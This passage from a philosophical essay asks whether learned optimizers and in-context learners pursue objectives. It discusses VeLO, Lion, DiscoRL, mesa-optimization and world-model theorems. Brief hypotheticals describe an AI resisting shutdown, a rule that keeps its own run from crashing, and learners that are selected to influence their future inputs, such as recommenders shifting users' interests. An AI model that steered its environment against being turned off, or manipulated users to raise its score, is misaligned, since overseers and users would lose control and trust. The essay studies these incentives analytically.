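This is still a difference of degree. The one-number rule ignores gradients when α = 0, so if meta-training starts there, meta-training is what makes the rule respond to gradients at all. Butlin could accept the tuned step size as an agent to a very slight degree, since the account is about minimal agency and allows systems to become agents gradually. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the account. Those who accept the account should expect to learn very little about what VeLO can do from the claim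 that it is an agent.

### One agent or 82,250?

When the optimizers analysed in 2020 trained a network with 82,250 parameters, the code ran 82,250 copies of the same small network, each with its own memory. It is unclear whether the agent would be each copy or all the copies together.

Butlin attributes goals to whole systems, because whole systems interact with their environments. This favours attributing any goal to the collection of copies rather than to a single copy. Meta-training scored the loss that all the copies produced together, and each copy's next gradient depends on what the others have just done. But the copies share no memory and exchange no signals except through the network they are training, and their number depends on the size of that network. VeLO's copies do share some information, which makes it easier to treat VeLO as one system.

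*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalises the difficulty, arguing that whether something has agency depends on the frame of reference used to describe it. Butlin applies the claim that artificial systems can be agents to particular implementations, not to abstract algorithms. On this view, if three laboratories ran VeLO at the same time, there would be three agents with a single shared learning history. None of the three running programs would itself have learned anything, although learning would still explain what they all do.

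### Identical rules with different histories

Suppose Evolution Strategies finds α = 0.32 on the two-step tasks. An engineer records the rule's changes, −0.32 for a gradient of 1 and −1.28 for a gradient of 4, then fits a second rule to them by supervised learning. The second rule also ends up with α = 0.32. On Butlin's account, the first rule could be an agent but the second could not, even though both would make the same updates on every task.

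Butlin accepts this kind of result, and agrees that a perfect replica of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first. The argument for relying on history is that theories about what happens at the moment of action don't easily distinguish DQN from AlexNet. Neither reasons much before producing an output, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

However, DQN and AlexNet also differ in what they compute now, because only DQN's network estimates later reward. A theory could use this difference without mentioning history. It might then also distinguish DQN from an imitator, because a network that copies only DQN's moves need not contain such estimates.

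*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* argues that we can't infer that a system is an agent from how it was trained. It compares calling every product of reinforcement learning an agent to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal". It says we should call a system's computation agentic only after finding out how it works, for example that it plans towards a goal it represents internally. Butlin relies on the fact that a system's behaviour affects what it later learns from, which the essay considers weak evidence of such planning. This does not refute Butlin, who never claims that the systems must plan, but it means we should not infer from Butlin's verdict that VeLO looks ahead.

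Dretske also defends the role of history by distinguishing what triggers a movement from what arranged the system so that the trigger has that effect. A run of large gradients triggers smaller steps in a learned optimizer, and meta-training explains why it has that effect. It explains this for the individual optimizer, because meta-training adjusted that optimizer's own weights, whereas natural selection probably explains only why stripes are common among zebras. But the explanation of how a disposition arose isn't part of the disposition. For example, the second rule with α = 0.32 has the same disposition as the first for a different reason.

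### Agency in several dimensions

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) suggests thinking of agency as having several dimensions, which may be more or less developed. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

VeLO would score low on most of them. It has little autonomy, because somebody has to start each run and it learns nothing new between runs, though it makes updates without further prompting once a run has started. Its efficacy is low because it directly affects only the parameters of another network. Intentionality requires a system to act for reasons, and Dung suggests that this may involve beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons. There is no evidence that VeLO has either.

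Dung follows Butlin in holding that planning requires sensitivity to instrumental value and that this sensitivity counts towards agency only if it is learned. Dung concludes that any system with this learned sensitivity can plan, at least minimally. Surprisingly, this means that if Evolution Strategies gives VeLO the sensitivity, VeLO can plan in this minimal sense even if it never considers a future step.

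Other accounts of agency have stricter requirements. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) holds that agents can develop new goals while pursuing the ones they were given. Nobody has reported a learned optimizer doing this. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted differently.

Within goal-directedness, Dung also distinguishes habitual control, in which a system has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, from goal-directed control, in which it represents the value of possible outcomes and works out which action would lead to the best one. Butlin's account of goals is not meant to capture this distinction, so a system that acts entirely from habit can still be an agent in Butlin's sense. After the stated end of a run, VeLO seems to act according to the elapsed time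 while the loss gets worse. This suggests that its control is habitual, but it is not evidence against VeLO being an agent in Butlin's sense.

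## Can a system pursue an objective without representing it or modelling the world?

On Butlin's account, VeLO can be an agent even if it acts entirely from habit. Many people would object that pursuing low loss takes more than a suitable learning history. They think the system must also represent low loss internally and use that representation to decide what to do. Some add that it must be able to predict the results of its actions.

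### Which part does the searching?

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches for options that score well on an objective it represents. They say ordinary learning algorithms meet this definition by searching through possible parameters. Inner training with a learned optimizer meets it for the same reason. For example, on the task with h = 1, the one-number rule moves x from 1 to 0.74, 0.55 and 0.40, and the losses at these four values are 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08.

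But the system that meets the definition is the whole training program. The loss function is in other code, and the update rule only supplies the next value to try. To run its own search, the rule would have to consider several updates and choose between them by expected loss. The studies of what learned optimizers compute report nothing like this.

Some short hand-written rules do search among updates. In backtracking line search, the code tries a large step, measures the loss, and keeps halving the step until the loss falls. Suppose it starts from x = 1 on the task with h = 8, where the loss is 4. Subtracting 1, 0.5 and 0.25 times the gradient gives losses of 196, 36 and 4. None of these is below 4, so the code tries 0.125, which brings both x and the loss to zero. If we count the loss function it calls as part of the rule, backtracking line search is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues'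 sense, whereas VeLO, with its two million weights, probably isn't.

It is debatable whether even gradient descent is a search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines search as evaluating several candidates and returning the best one, and gives gradient descent as a central example. But plain gradient descent returns the last point it reaches, which may not be the best one it found. On the task with h = 8, the one-number rule goes from a loss of 4 to 4.8 and continues from there. Engineers often complete the search by saving copies of the network during training and keeping the best, but the update rule plays no part in that choice.

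Hubinger and colleagues focus on search because they assume that a system that searches can be expected to follow the same objective in new situations. They contrast plants, which only carry out heuristics that evolution selected, with humans, who search for ways to achieve their objectives and so do things that evolution never selected, such as building computers. They also say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. The apparent lack of search in learned optimizers is therefore a good reason to doubt that they will find new ways to lower the loss, but it doesn't prove that they have no goal.

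### Solving a problem and steering an environment

In *Two senses of "optimizer"*, Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, points out that people use the word both for systems that solve a formal problem and for systems that push their environment in a particular direction. A linear program solver, which finds the best values that satisfy a set of linear constraints, is an optimizer only in the first sense. If somebody connected it to a video game, we would have no reason to expect its outputs to win. A simple reinforcement learning agent that looks up its moves in a table can learn to win the game, although it runs no optimization algorithm internally.

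Skalse lists gradient descent among the solvers, which seems right for a complete training program that receives a formal problem and returns a network. But for the update rule alone, the network is part of the environment, because the rule changes the network, receives a new gradient and changes the network again. Skalse allows that a reinforcement learning agent may steer only the environment it runs in, and by the same reasoning an update rule may steer only a network's parameters. This makes a learned optimizer more like the agent with the table than the linear program solver.

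Skalse anticipates the objection that nothing clearly separates a computer from its surroundings. One commenter argues that a running solver is a physical thing that rearranges matter, so every solver also optimizes its environment. Skalse responds by comparing a computer that solves linear programs very quickly with one that also tries to stop people turning it off. Both change the state of a computer, but they are plainly different, and the first might be the better solver. Another commenter adds that a program inevitably changes its surroundings by running, but steers them only if it systematically brings about a certain state. Skalse accepts that the distinction can break down, and says that people should check how far it does in each case.

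Suppose that certain parameter values crashed the program in which a learned optimizer trains a network, and that meta-training gave crashed runs a very bad score. Evolution Strategies would then favour rules that avoid those values, and the finished rule would help to keep its own run going. It could do this without representing crashes, by taking smaller steps when gradients look a certain way.

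### Control without search

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski objects more directly to the search-based definition and divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process can try any option, get feedback and try another, and only its final choice matters. A controller gets a single path, and each action affects what it can do next.

A heat-seeking missile is Demski's main example of a controller. It may use a simple model to track its target and calculate its course from a formula. It represents the target and steers towards it, but under the search-based definition it has no goal because it doesn't search. Demski thinks systems become "agent-like" before they start to search. A controller also doesn't have to represent its objective in any one place. An ordinary thermostat stores a target temperature, but a more complicated one could link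 many sensors to many actuators without any single part representing the target. Demski thinks plants are like this.

Selection and control can also occur inside one another, as they do in learned optimizers. A search algorithm has to choose which option to evaluate next. Each evaluation takes computing time, so Demski regards this choice as a control problem whose target is to find a good option quickly. In inner training, the search runs through the network's parameters, and the update rule is the controller that chooses where to look next. VeLO has a fixed number of steps and can't recover a wasted one. Meta-training, in turn, is a search through possible controllers.

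So an update rule can steer towards low loss without searching. However, a controller's objective is harder to identify. Demski notes that observers may have to infer it from the controller's behaviour, and that no single objective is the correct one to measure the controller against. Observers also have to decide what else the controller could have done, since it takes only one path. The same difficulties arose in choosing between VeLO's candidate objectives.

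Demski later applied the distinction to learned systems. A mesa-searcher reaches its objective by internal search, while a mesa-controller is any learned system that steers effectively towards an objective, including by thermostat-like feedback or memorised responses. "Mesa-controller" may then mean little more than "competent". Demski suggested limiting the term to non-myopic systems, roughly those that don't aim only at immediate results, but did not settle on a definition of myopia. VeLO might qualify, because meta-training rewarded its early steps only for their effect on the final loss. The original one-number rule would not qualify, because meta-training scored it after a single step.

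### Lion, a learned rule that anyone could have written

The argument from sameness doesn't depend on what counts as search. It starts from the fact that a machine can find a rule that a person might have written. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found an optimizer called Lion by searching through computer programs. Lion keeps one running average of past gradients, m. Given a new gradient g, it does the following for each parameter w:

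- direction = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)
- w becomes w − learning rate × (direction + λw)
- m becomes 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign function returns 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and λ sets the strength of weight decay. If m is 0.5 and g is −2, the weighted sum is 0.25, so the direction is 1 and Lion lowers the parameter, even though the latest gradient alone would raise it. If g is −5, the sum is −0.05, and Lion raises the parameter by the same amount if we leave out weight decay.

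The search started with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each round, the code picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered a line in the copy. It then added the copy to the population and removed the oldest program. A program's score was the validation result of small networks trained with it, which took up to 20 minutes each. Each search produced between 200,000 and 300,000 programs. Chen and colleagues then tested the promising ones on much larger tasks, because some did well only on the small ones.

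The original program behind Lion took the arcsine of the gradient, calculated a hyperbolic cosine that it never used, and used three lines to compute a sign. Chen and colleagues deleted the parts that made no difference and rewrote the rest. The result is quite close to signSGD, an earlier hand-written optimizer that also uses only the sign. The same search also produced programs resembling AdaGrad and AdaBelief, two optimizers that people had already written.

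Suppose an engineer had written Lion's few lines on a hunch. Few people would say that the program pursued low loss. The Lion that came from the search has the same lines and computes the same updates so, on this argument, being found by a search does not give a program a goal.

A historical theorist can reply that identical programs may still differ in what they are for. Lion uses a sign operation because programs that used one scored better in the search, whereas the hyperbolic cosine survived without contributing anything. The theorist can therefore say that the sign operation has a function and the hyperbolic cosine had none. On Butlin's account, the reasons for calling VeLO an agent also seem to apply to Lion, because the search scored programs on complete training runs.

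This reply works better for functions than for goals. People wrote AdamW, a search altered it, and people then simplified the result into Lion. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a later version called RLion uses an arctangent because the abrupt sign function can stop some models from converging. Anyone who thinks the search gave Lion a goal has to explain whether the goal survived this rewriting. A function could survive, since engineers kept the parts that lowered the loss. It is harder to believe that rewriting a program could give it a goal or remove one.

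People who think that even a thermostat has a modest goal would reject the starting point of the argument from sameness, because they would say that the hand-written Lion has one too. The argument also shows much less about VeLO. Anyone can see from Lion's code that it contains no comparison of outcomes and no target, but nobody can yet check VeLO's weights for these. Even if learning doesn't *by itself* make a program pursue anything, it can produce programs that no person would have written, and one of those might contain a search or a model that would make it pursue something.

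### What general agents have to know

Another argument against attributing goals to learned optimizers concerns whether they can predict the effects of their actions. If pursuing an objective means acting because of those effects, it seems to require some way of predicting them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that appears to support this.

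They consider an agent that receives a goal as input and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. Its environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, there are at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

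Under these assumptions, anyone who knows how the agent responds to each goal can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 51 sub-goals and 0.01 for goals with 5,001. If the agent achieves half the best possible success rate, the bound for 51 sub-goals rises to 0.14. An agent that can achieve long goals even moderately well must therefore contain quite accurate information about its environment.

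The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The agent must press the button ten times, and it can bet that the door will open at most r times or more than r times. If each press has a 70% chance of opening the door, the better bet is "more than 6" when r is 6, which wins 65% of the time, and "at most 7" when r is 7, which wins 62% of the time. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch bets between r = 6 and r = 7 can infer that the chance of the door opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without looking inside the agent.

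A second theorem shows that when agents are perfect at goals concerning only the next state, their choices set no useful limits on the probabilities. For example, if the red button opens the door more often than the blue one, always pressing red is best whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5.

### What this implies for a system with one task

A learned optimizer does not fit the first theorem, because it has no input for a goal. We can't give VeLO a choice between raising the loss at most seven times and raising it more than seven times. We could treat each loss function as a different goal, but every goal would still be to make a number smaller. VeLO also doesn't receive the whole state of the training program, and a run can't return to step 1 once it has reached step 2.

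The one-number rule shows how little information a narrow system needs. It lowers the loss on every task with h below about 7.6, so an observer who knows only that it works can't tell whether h is 0.5 or 5. The value 17/65 carries some information about meta-training, since someone who knew the meta-objective and that one task had h = 1 could work out that the other had h = 4. But carrying information doesn't make the value a model that the rule uses for prediction, just as a key carries information about the lock it fits but doesn't use it to predict what will happen when it turns.

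*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything, and to less general agents. That removes one mismatch with VeLO, but VeLO still lacks a goal input. The first theorem implies only that a system without a world model can't reliably achieve a wide range of long goals, so such a system may still have goals. Richens and colleagues also say the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

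An older theorem seems to cover narrow systems as well. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970, in a paper whose title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator here is anything that keeps an outcome steady. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that the theorem does not establish what the title states, because it covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

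The theorem's idea of a model is also very weak. Richens and colleagues explain that, under strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the regulator must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this pattern of responses as a model, even if the response is the same in every state. If we treat the one-number rule's step size as its action, that action is 0.26 wherever x is. The rule regulates x well on many tasks, so this constant action would count as a model of them, even though it doesn't distinguish between them.

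Virgo and colleagues use a different notion of a model to prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) summarises it, an outside observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates based on what it senses. But the model may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues deal with apparent counterexamples. So under their theorem we can say that VeLO has a model, but this gives us no reason to think that VeLO can predict anything.

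### Controllers and habits that work without predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent system can keep looking at the world instead of representing it. Richens and colleagues reject this for general agents, but it describes inner training well. After each update, the code calculates a new gradient at the network's actual parameters, so the update rule doesn't have to predict one. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* notes that many feedback controllers work well even when the engineers' model of the controlled system is slightly wrong, because the next measurement reveals the error and the controller corrects for it.

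Someone adjusting a shower does much the same. They turn the tap, feel the water and turn it again, knowing nothing about the boiler, and we would still say that they are trying to get warm water. But they do know which way to turn the tap for hotter water, and would try the other way if that didn't work. The minus sign in the one-number rule is equivalent to knowing which way to turn the tap, but the rule has no equivalent of trying the other way, as its response to reversed updates shows.

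Human habits give less support to the view that a system can have a goal without a model. Flipping the switch on entering a dark room normally gets people light without any thought about circuits, but they often do it during a power cut too, even though they know it won't work. It seems more accurate to say that the person wants light and has a useful habit than that the habit wants light. VeLO's updates after the stated end of a run are like flipping the switch in a power cut, but there is no independent evidence that anything in VeLO corresponds to the person who wants light.

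### Do gradient statistics model the loss surface?

Learned optimizers store information about the loss surface, including running averages of gradients and of their squares. Whether this amounts to a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and says that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment. A rough, local model of the loss could therefore count as a world model, as long as the system can use it to predict the effects of its outputs.

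A single gradient is enough to predict roughly how a step will change the loss. At x = 1 on the task with h = 1, the gradient is 1, so subtracting 0.26 from x should lower the loss by about 0.26. It actually falls by 0.23. On the task with h = 8, by the same calculation, the one-number rule's first step should take the loss from 4 to −12.7, which is impossible, and the loss actually rises to 4.8. The rule itself makes neither prediction. It receives the gradient as a thermostat receives a temperature, and never compares an expected loss with the actual one.

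Averages of past gradients come closer to a model. Forecasters use the same kind of average to predict the next value in a series, so momentum can be read as a forecast that the next gradient will resemble recent ones. But this forecast doesn't depend on which update the rule is about to make. To guide a choice between updates, a prediction has to vary with the update, as the probabilities in Richens and colleagues' theorem vary with the action.

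The rule that works out h from two successive gradients has a model of this kind. On the task with h = 10, once x has reached −1.62 and the gradient is −16.2, the model predicts that changing x by d will produce a gradient of −16.2 + 10d. The rule picks the d that makes this zero, which is 1.62. Much like Demski's missile, it has a target and predicts the effect of its update, but doesn't search. Some hand-written algorithms both search and build a model. According to Demski, estimation-of-distribution algorithms model which regions of the search space score well.

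These examples suggest that a world model isn't enough for an interesting kind of agency, since few people would say that a rule that divides one difference by another wants anything. The examples also show what would count as evidence that VeLO predicts the effects of its updates. Researchers could pause VeLO at many points, apply updates of several sizes to copies of the network, and record the resulting losses. They could then test whether they can calculate the loss for each size of update from VeLO's internal state with a simple formula. If so, they could alter the state to raise only the predicted loss for large updates. VeLO should then take smaller steps if it uses the prediction, and behave as before if the information is present but unused.

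## What changes when the update rule is given no loss to lower?

VeLO and the other learned optimizers discussed so far receive the gradient of a loss, and following it explains much of their success. Some learned update rules never receive a gradient of the quantity that meta-training selected them to improve. They have to improve that quantity using other information, which might seem to strengthen the case that they pursue it.

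### Learning useful features without labels

In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) meta-trained an update rule for unlabelled data, such as photographs without captions. The rule trains a network to convert each input into a list of numbers, called features, that should make inputs easy to classify later with a few labelled examples.

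The rule gives every neuron a small network, and these networks all share the same weights. Each one receives its neuron's activity and a signal from the layer above. How a connection changes depends on the outputs of the small networks at its two ends. In ordinary training, the signals sent backwards through a network start from the loss, but here there is no loss, so the small networks generate the signals themselves.

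Only meta-training uses labels. It fits a simple linear classifier to the features of some labelled examples, measures the classifier's error on others, and sums these errors over the run to get the meta-objective. The finished rule receives neither labels nor errors. It still worked on networks with new widths and depths, and on text, although meta-training had used only images. It sometimes outperformed existing unsupervised methods.

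Suppose a dataset contains photographs of black and white cats and dogs. One user wants to sort them by species and another by colour. The update rule receives the same photographs either way, so it makes the same updates, even if the resulting features are useless to one of them. Similarly, a young squirrel buries nuts before its first winter because doing so helped earlier squirrels survive, but it has no information about winter.

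### Rewards in place of a loss

In reinforcement learning, the environment supplies rewards, and a person normally writes the formula that turns them into updates. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) replaced that formula with a network called the learned policy gradient.

In each situation, the agent outputs probabilities for its actions and a list of 30 numbers called predictions, although nothing specifies what they predict. The update rule is an LSTM that runs backwards over a short stretch of play. For each step, it receives the reward, the probability of the action the agent took, the agent's predictions before and after the step, and whether the episode ended. It outputs a number for how much to strengthen or weaken that action, and a target for the predictions. The meta-objective is the agent's return (its total reward, with later rewards discounted)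 at the end of training.

In the earlier game, where going right leads to a chest worth 10, such a rule could pass credit back much as Q-learning does. Suppose the agent makes only one prediction, y, which starts at zero and always moves all the way to its target. The rule sets both the target and the amount by which it strengthens the action to the reward plus the next y. Once the agent has opened the chest, its prediction in front of the chest is 10, so the next time it goes right, the rule strengthens that action by 10.

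A rule that set y to −10 in front of the chest, and subtracted y instead of adding it, would train the agent in exactly the same way. The meaning of y depends on how the rule sets and uses it, and meta-training has to find a way of setting y and a way of using it that work together.

Oh and colleagues meta-trained the rule on small grid worlds and simple chains of choices with delayed rewards. The 30 predictions came to encode expected future reward almost as accurately as a standard hand-designed method estimates it, and they also contained information about rewards over shorter timescales. A variant that received a ready-made estimate of future reward did much worse than the full rule. Agents trained with the full rule outscored humans on 14 Atari games, although meta-training had included nothing nearly as complex. Overall, the rule still performed worse on Atari than the best hand-designed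 algorithms.

### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), took the idea much further. They meta-trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and a second, Disco103, on those games plus the ProcGen and DMLab-30 environments.

A DiscoRL agent outputs a policy (its probabilities for each action) and two sets of predictions with no fixed meaning. One set depends only on the situation, and the other also depends on the action. The agent also produces outputs whose meaning people fixed in advance, including an estimate of each action's value. The update rule, which Oh and colleagues call a meta-network, receives all these outputs and the rewards over a short stretch of play, then sets targets for the policy and the two sets of predictions. For example, if the policy gives left and right a 50% probability each, the targets might be 30% and 70%. Ordinary code then adjusts the agent's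 network to bring its outputs closer to the targets. The agent therefore lowers a loss, its distance from the targets, but the update rule creates that loss rather than being given it.

The meta-objective is again the agents' return. Many agents train in parallel with the same rule, each in its own environment. The code backpropagates through a series of each agent's updates to work out how a small change to the rule would have changed the agent and, in turn, its return. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 took 128 agents and 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores, and Disco103 took 206 agents and 60 hours on twice as many cores.

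Disco57 reportedly scored 13.86 on Atari, averaged over the middle half of the results, higher than any published hand-designed rule. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, which was not used in its meta-training, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition for the difficult dungeon game NetHack. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on the survival game Crafter and came close to the best existing system on the puzzle game Sokoban.

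The free predictions did more than duplicate the value estimates. They often rose sharply just before important events such as large rewards, and they carried information about how undecided the agent's policy would later be. They also depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimates did. Changing the predictions for later steps strongly affected the targets for the current step, so the rule used predictions to set other predictions, as in the chest example.

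### What is in the rule and what is in the agent?

Once meta-training ends, the rule's weights stay fixed. If a new agent learns that a chest lies to the right, that information is stored in the agent's network. The rule contains only a general method for turning rewards and predictions into targets. When a prediction rises before a large reward, the rise comes from the agent's network, although the rule trained the network to produce it.

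These predictions are also about events in the game. Some depend on the action the agent might take, but none is known to depend on the *target* the rule might set. To choose between targets by their results, the rule would need to predict how each one would change the agent. The analysis of DiscoRL's predictions is therefore evidence that its agents predict events, but not that the rule predicts the effects of its own updates.

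Disco103 has its own memory, which it keeps from one update to the next. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested this memory by resetting it to zero after every update. With the memory intact, agents learned well in Catch, a simple game, when the code multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. With the resets, they learned well only when the multiplier was 1 or more. The memory helps the rule adjust to the size of the rewards, much as Adam adjusts to the size of gradients.

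An agent trained by DiscoRL could have a goal even if the update rule has none. Butlin counts DQN as an agent because it learns which actions make later rewards possible, and an agent that learns from DiscoRL to go right for the chest has a similar learning history. Meta-training is also sensitive to instrumental value, so the rule might count as an agent too, but because of a different learning process.

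### A goal or proxies that worked?

Someone who thinks learned optimizers pursue goals can point out that these rules contribute much more to success than VeLO does. In *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small-scale version of DiscoRL's meta-training, agents trained by the rule with its initial random weights did no better than random play on the meta-training games. After meta-training, the rule closed 88% to 98% of the gap between random play and DQN on three groups of those games. A gradient supplied to the rule can't explain this improvement, because the rule had the same inputs before and after meta-training.

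This shows how much the rule learned, but what it learned could still be a set of proxies, quantities worth increasing or tracking because they usually accompany high return. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for programs that compute an agent's loss and rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a hand-written method that corrects predictions as the rule in the chest example does. This method does not measure whether the agent is getting better at the game. Selection for high return can therefore produce a formula that merely corrects predictions, and few people would say the formula wants the agent to succeed.

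In a commentary on DiscoRL, Lehman (2025) says that meta-training improved the rule through many small changes that worked in practice, not through insight. But humans are also products of many small changes, so this does not show that the rule lacks a goal. Lehman adds that the design of the meta-network limits which algorithms it can express, so people still determine much of what meta-training can find.

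Without a supplied loss, there is a weaker case that the unsupervised rule has a goal, because the rule receives no information about whether its features are useful. The other two rules receive rewards, so their possible goal can be described as "raise whatever reward is supplied" instead of "lower whatever loss is supplied". Reversing every reward would make them train agents to lose points, just as reversed gradients make a learned optimizer raise the loss.

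Gaspard's experiment fits this description well. Its games were random neural networks, and half of the reward came from matching the choices of another random network. Nothing in these games was worth achieving, but the resulting update rule still beat its untrained version on all six human-designed games Gaspard tried, including Space Invaders, though it did worse than DQN on all six. These results come from a single meta-training run and varied widely between agents.

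A rule that changed its approach when training went badly would be better evidence of a goal. Luo tested agents trained by Disco103 after sudden changes to their task. After their observations were reversed, the agents ended with a score of 0.992, where 1 is perfect play. With the rule's memory frozen, they scored 1.000. The memory is the most obvious place for the rule to store information about a failure, so the agents probably recovered because the rule applied much the same method to new experience.

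Another test reversed the effects of the agents' actions in Catch. Disco103 recovered much better than DQN when DQN stored far more experience from before the change, but DQN did slightly better when Luo gave both the same amount of storage. Much of Disco103's apparent advantage therefore came from how quickly old data disappeared.

In games with a partner, it is unclear which return the rule might be pursuing. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. In short navigation runs, the team's return rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with its partner's untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than when both were untrained. The rule also does not account for how its updates will affect what the partner learns. Meta-training used games with a single learner,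 where high return with a particular partner and skill with any partner never differed, so it could not have selected for one over the other.

### Short-sighted learners and an outer loop

Selection by return over a whole training run favours updates whose benefits come later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that an outer loop can have this effect even on learners meant to be short-sighted. They worried about systems that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender meant to predict what users will click could instead make its users more predictable.

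The outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything the best have learned, and then randomly changes the learning rates. This is much simpler than meta-training a neural update rule, but both select learners by their results.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises the expected error on that number to about 1.25, but removes the error on the first number from the next step on.

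The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous choice, with these rewards:

| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues set the learner's discount on later rewards so that its own updates counted only the current reward, which should lead it to defect.

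The learners almost never sacrificed present results for later ones in either test without the outer loop, but they often did with population-based training and large populations. More frequent copying made this more common, as did larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy.

Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations, one of which is that the outer loop scores learners over a longer period than their own updates do. When they replaced population-based training with a reinforcement-learning outer loop, cooperation appeared only if the score covered more than one step.

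The other explanation is a correlation between present and past choices, which can matter even when the outer loop evaluates a single step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to score about 0, while one that usually defects scores about −0.5. The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. In three of five runs, a short-sighted version of Q-learning kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time because its reward estimates mixed up the effect of cooperating now with the benefit of having cooperated before.

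The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer gives a learner an advantage in the outer loop. Swapping brought the results of both tests back to nearly normal, although learners in small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

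In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also produced faster and larger changes in users' interests and in who used the service. Among learners with an accuracy below 60%, it caused less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would influence users. It therefore shows that an outer loop can increase such influence, but not how common the problem is in real services.

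These experiments show that limiting what a learner's own updates take into account doesn't necessarily limit what the learner comes to do. The same applies to update rules when meta-training scores them on complete runs. This is useful in DiscoRL because an agent that explores now may earn less reward but get better experience to learn from.

Krueger and colleagues say that a learner "pursues" an incentive if it performs the behaviour the incentive favours. This is a weak sense of the word. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner under population-based training is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It has no inputs, so it can't detect whether cooperation will be rewarded in a given environment. The outer loop copied numbers that happened to do well, just as meta-training moved the one-number rule towards 17/65.

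A learner could provide better evidence of deliberate pursuit if it received information about its situation, such as a signal showing whether it was about to move to another copy of the environment. If it cooperated only when it was going to stay, and had not previously been selected to respond to that signal, the later reward would explain its choice much better than a habit of cooperating would.

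## Does in-context learning in transformers come closer to pursuing an objective?

VeLO and DiscoRL each train a separate network by changing its parameters. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can also learn without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a language model will probably continue with "pain", although the prompt never mentions French. In-context learning depends on attention, an operation that combines information from different parts of the input.

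A transformer that learns this way is a learned optimizer in a broad sense. Each prompt resembles a short inner training run, in which the examples are the training data and the unfinished case is the test. Pretraining resembles meta-training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, which favours weights that turn the examples in a prompt into good predictions. What the model learns from the prompt exists only in temporary activations.

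### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues found weights that make a single attention layer perform one step of gradient descent. They used linear attention, which leaves out a normalisation step called softmax.

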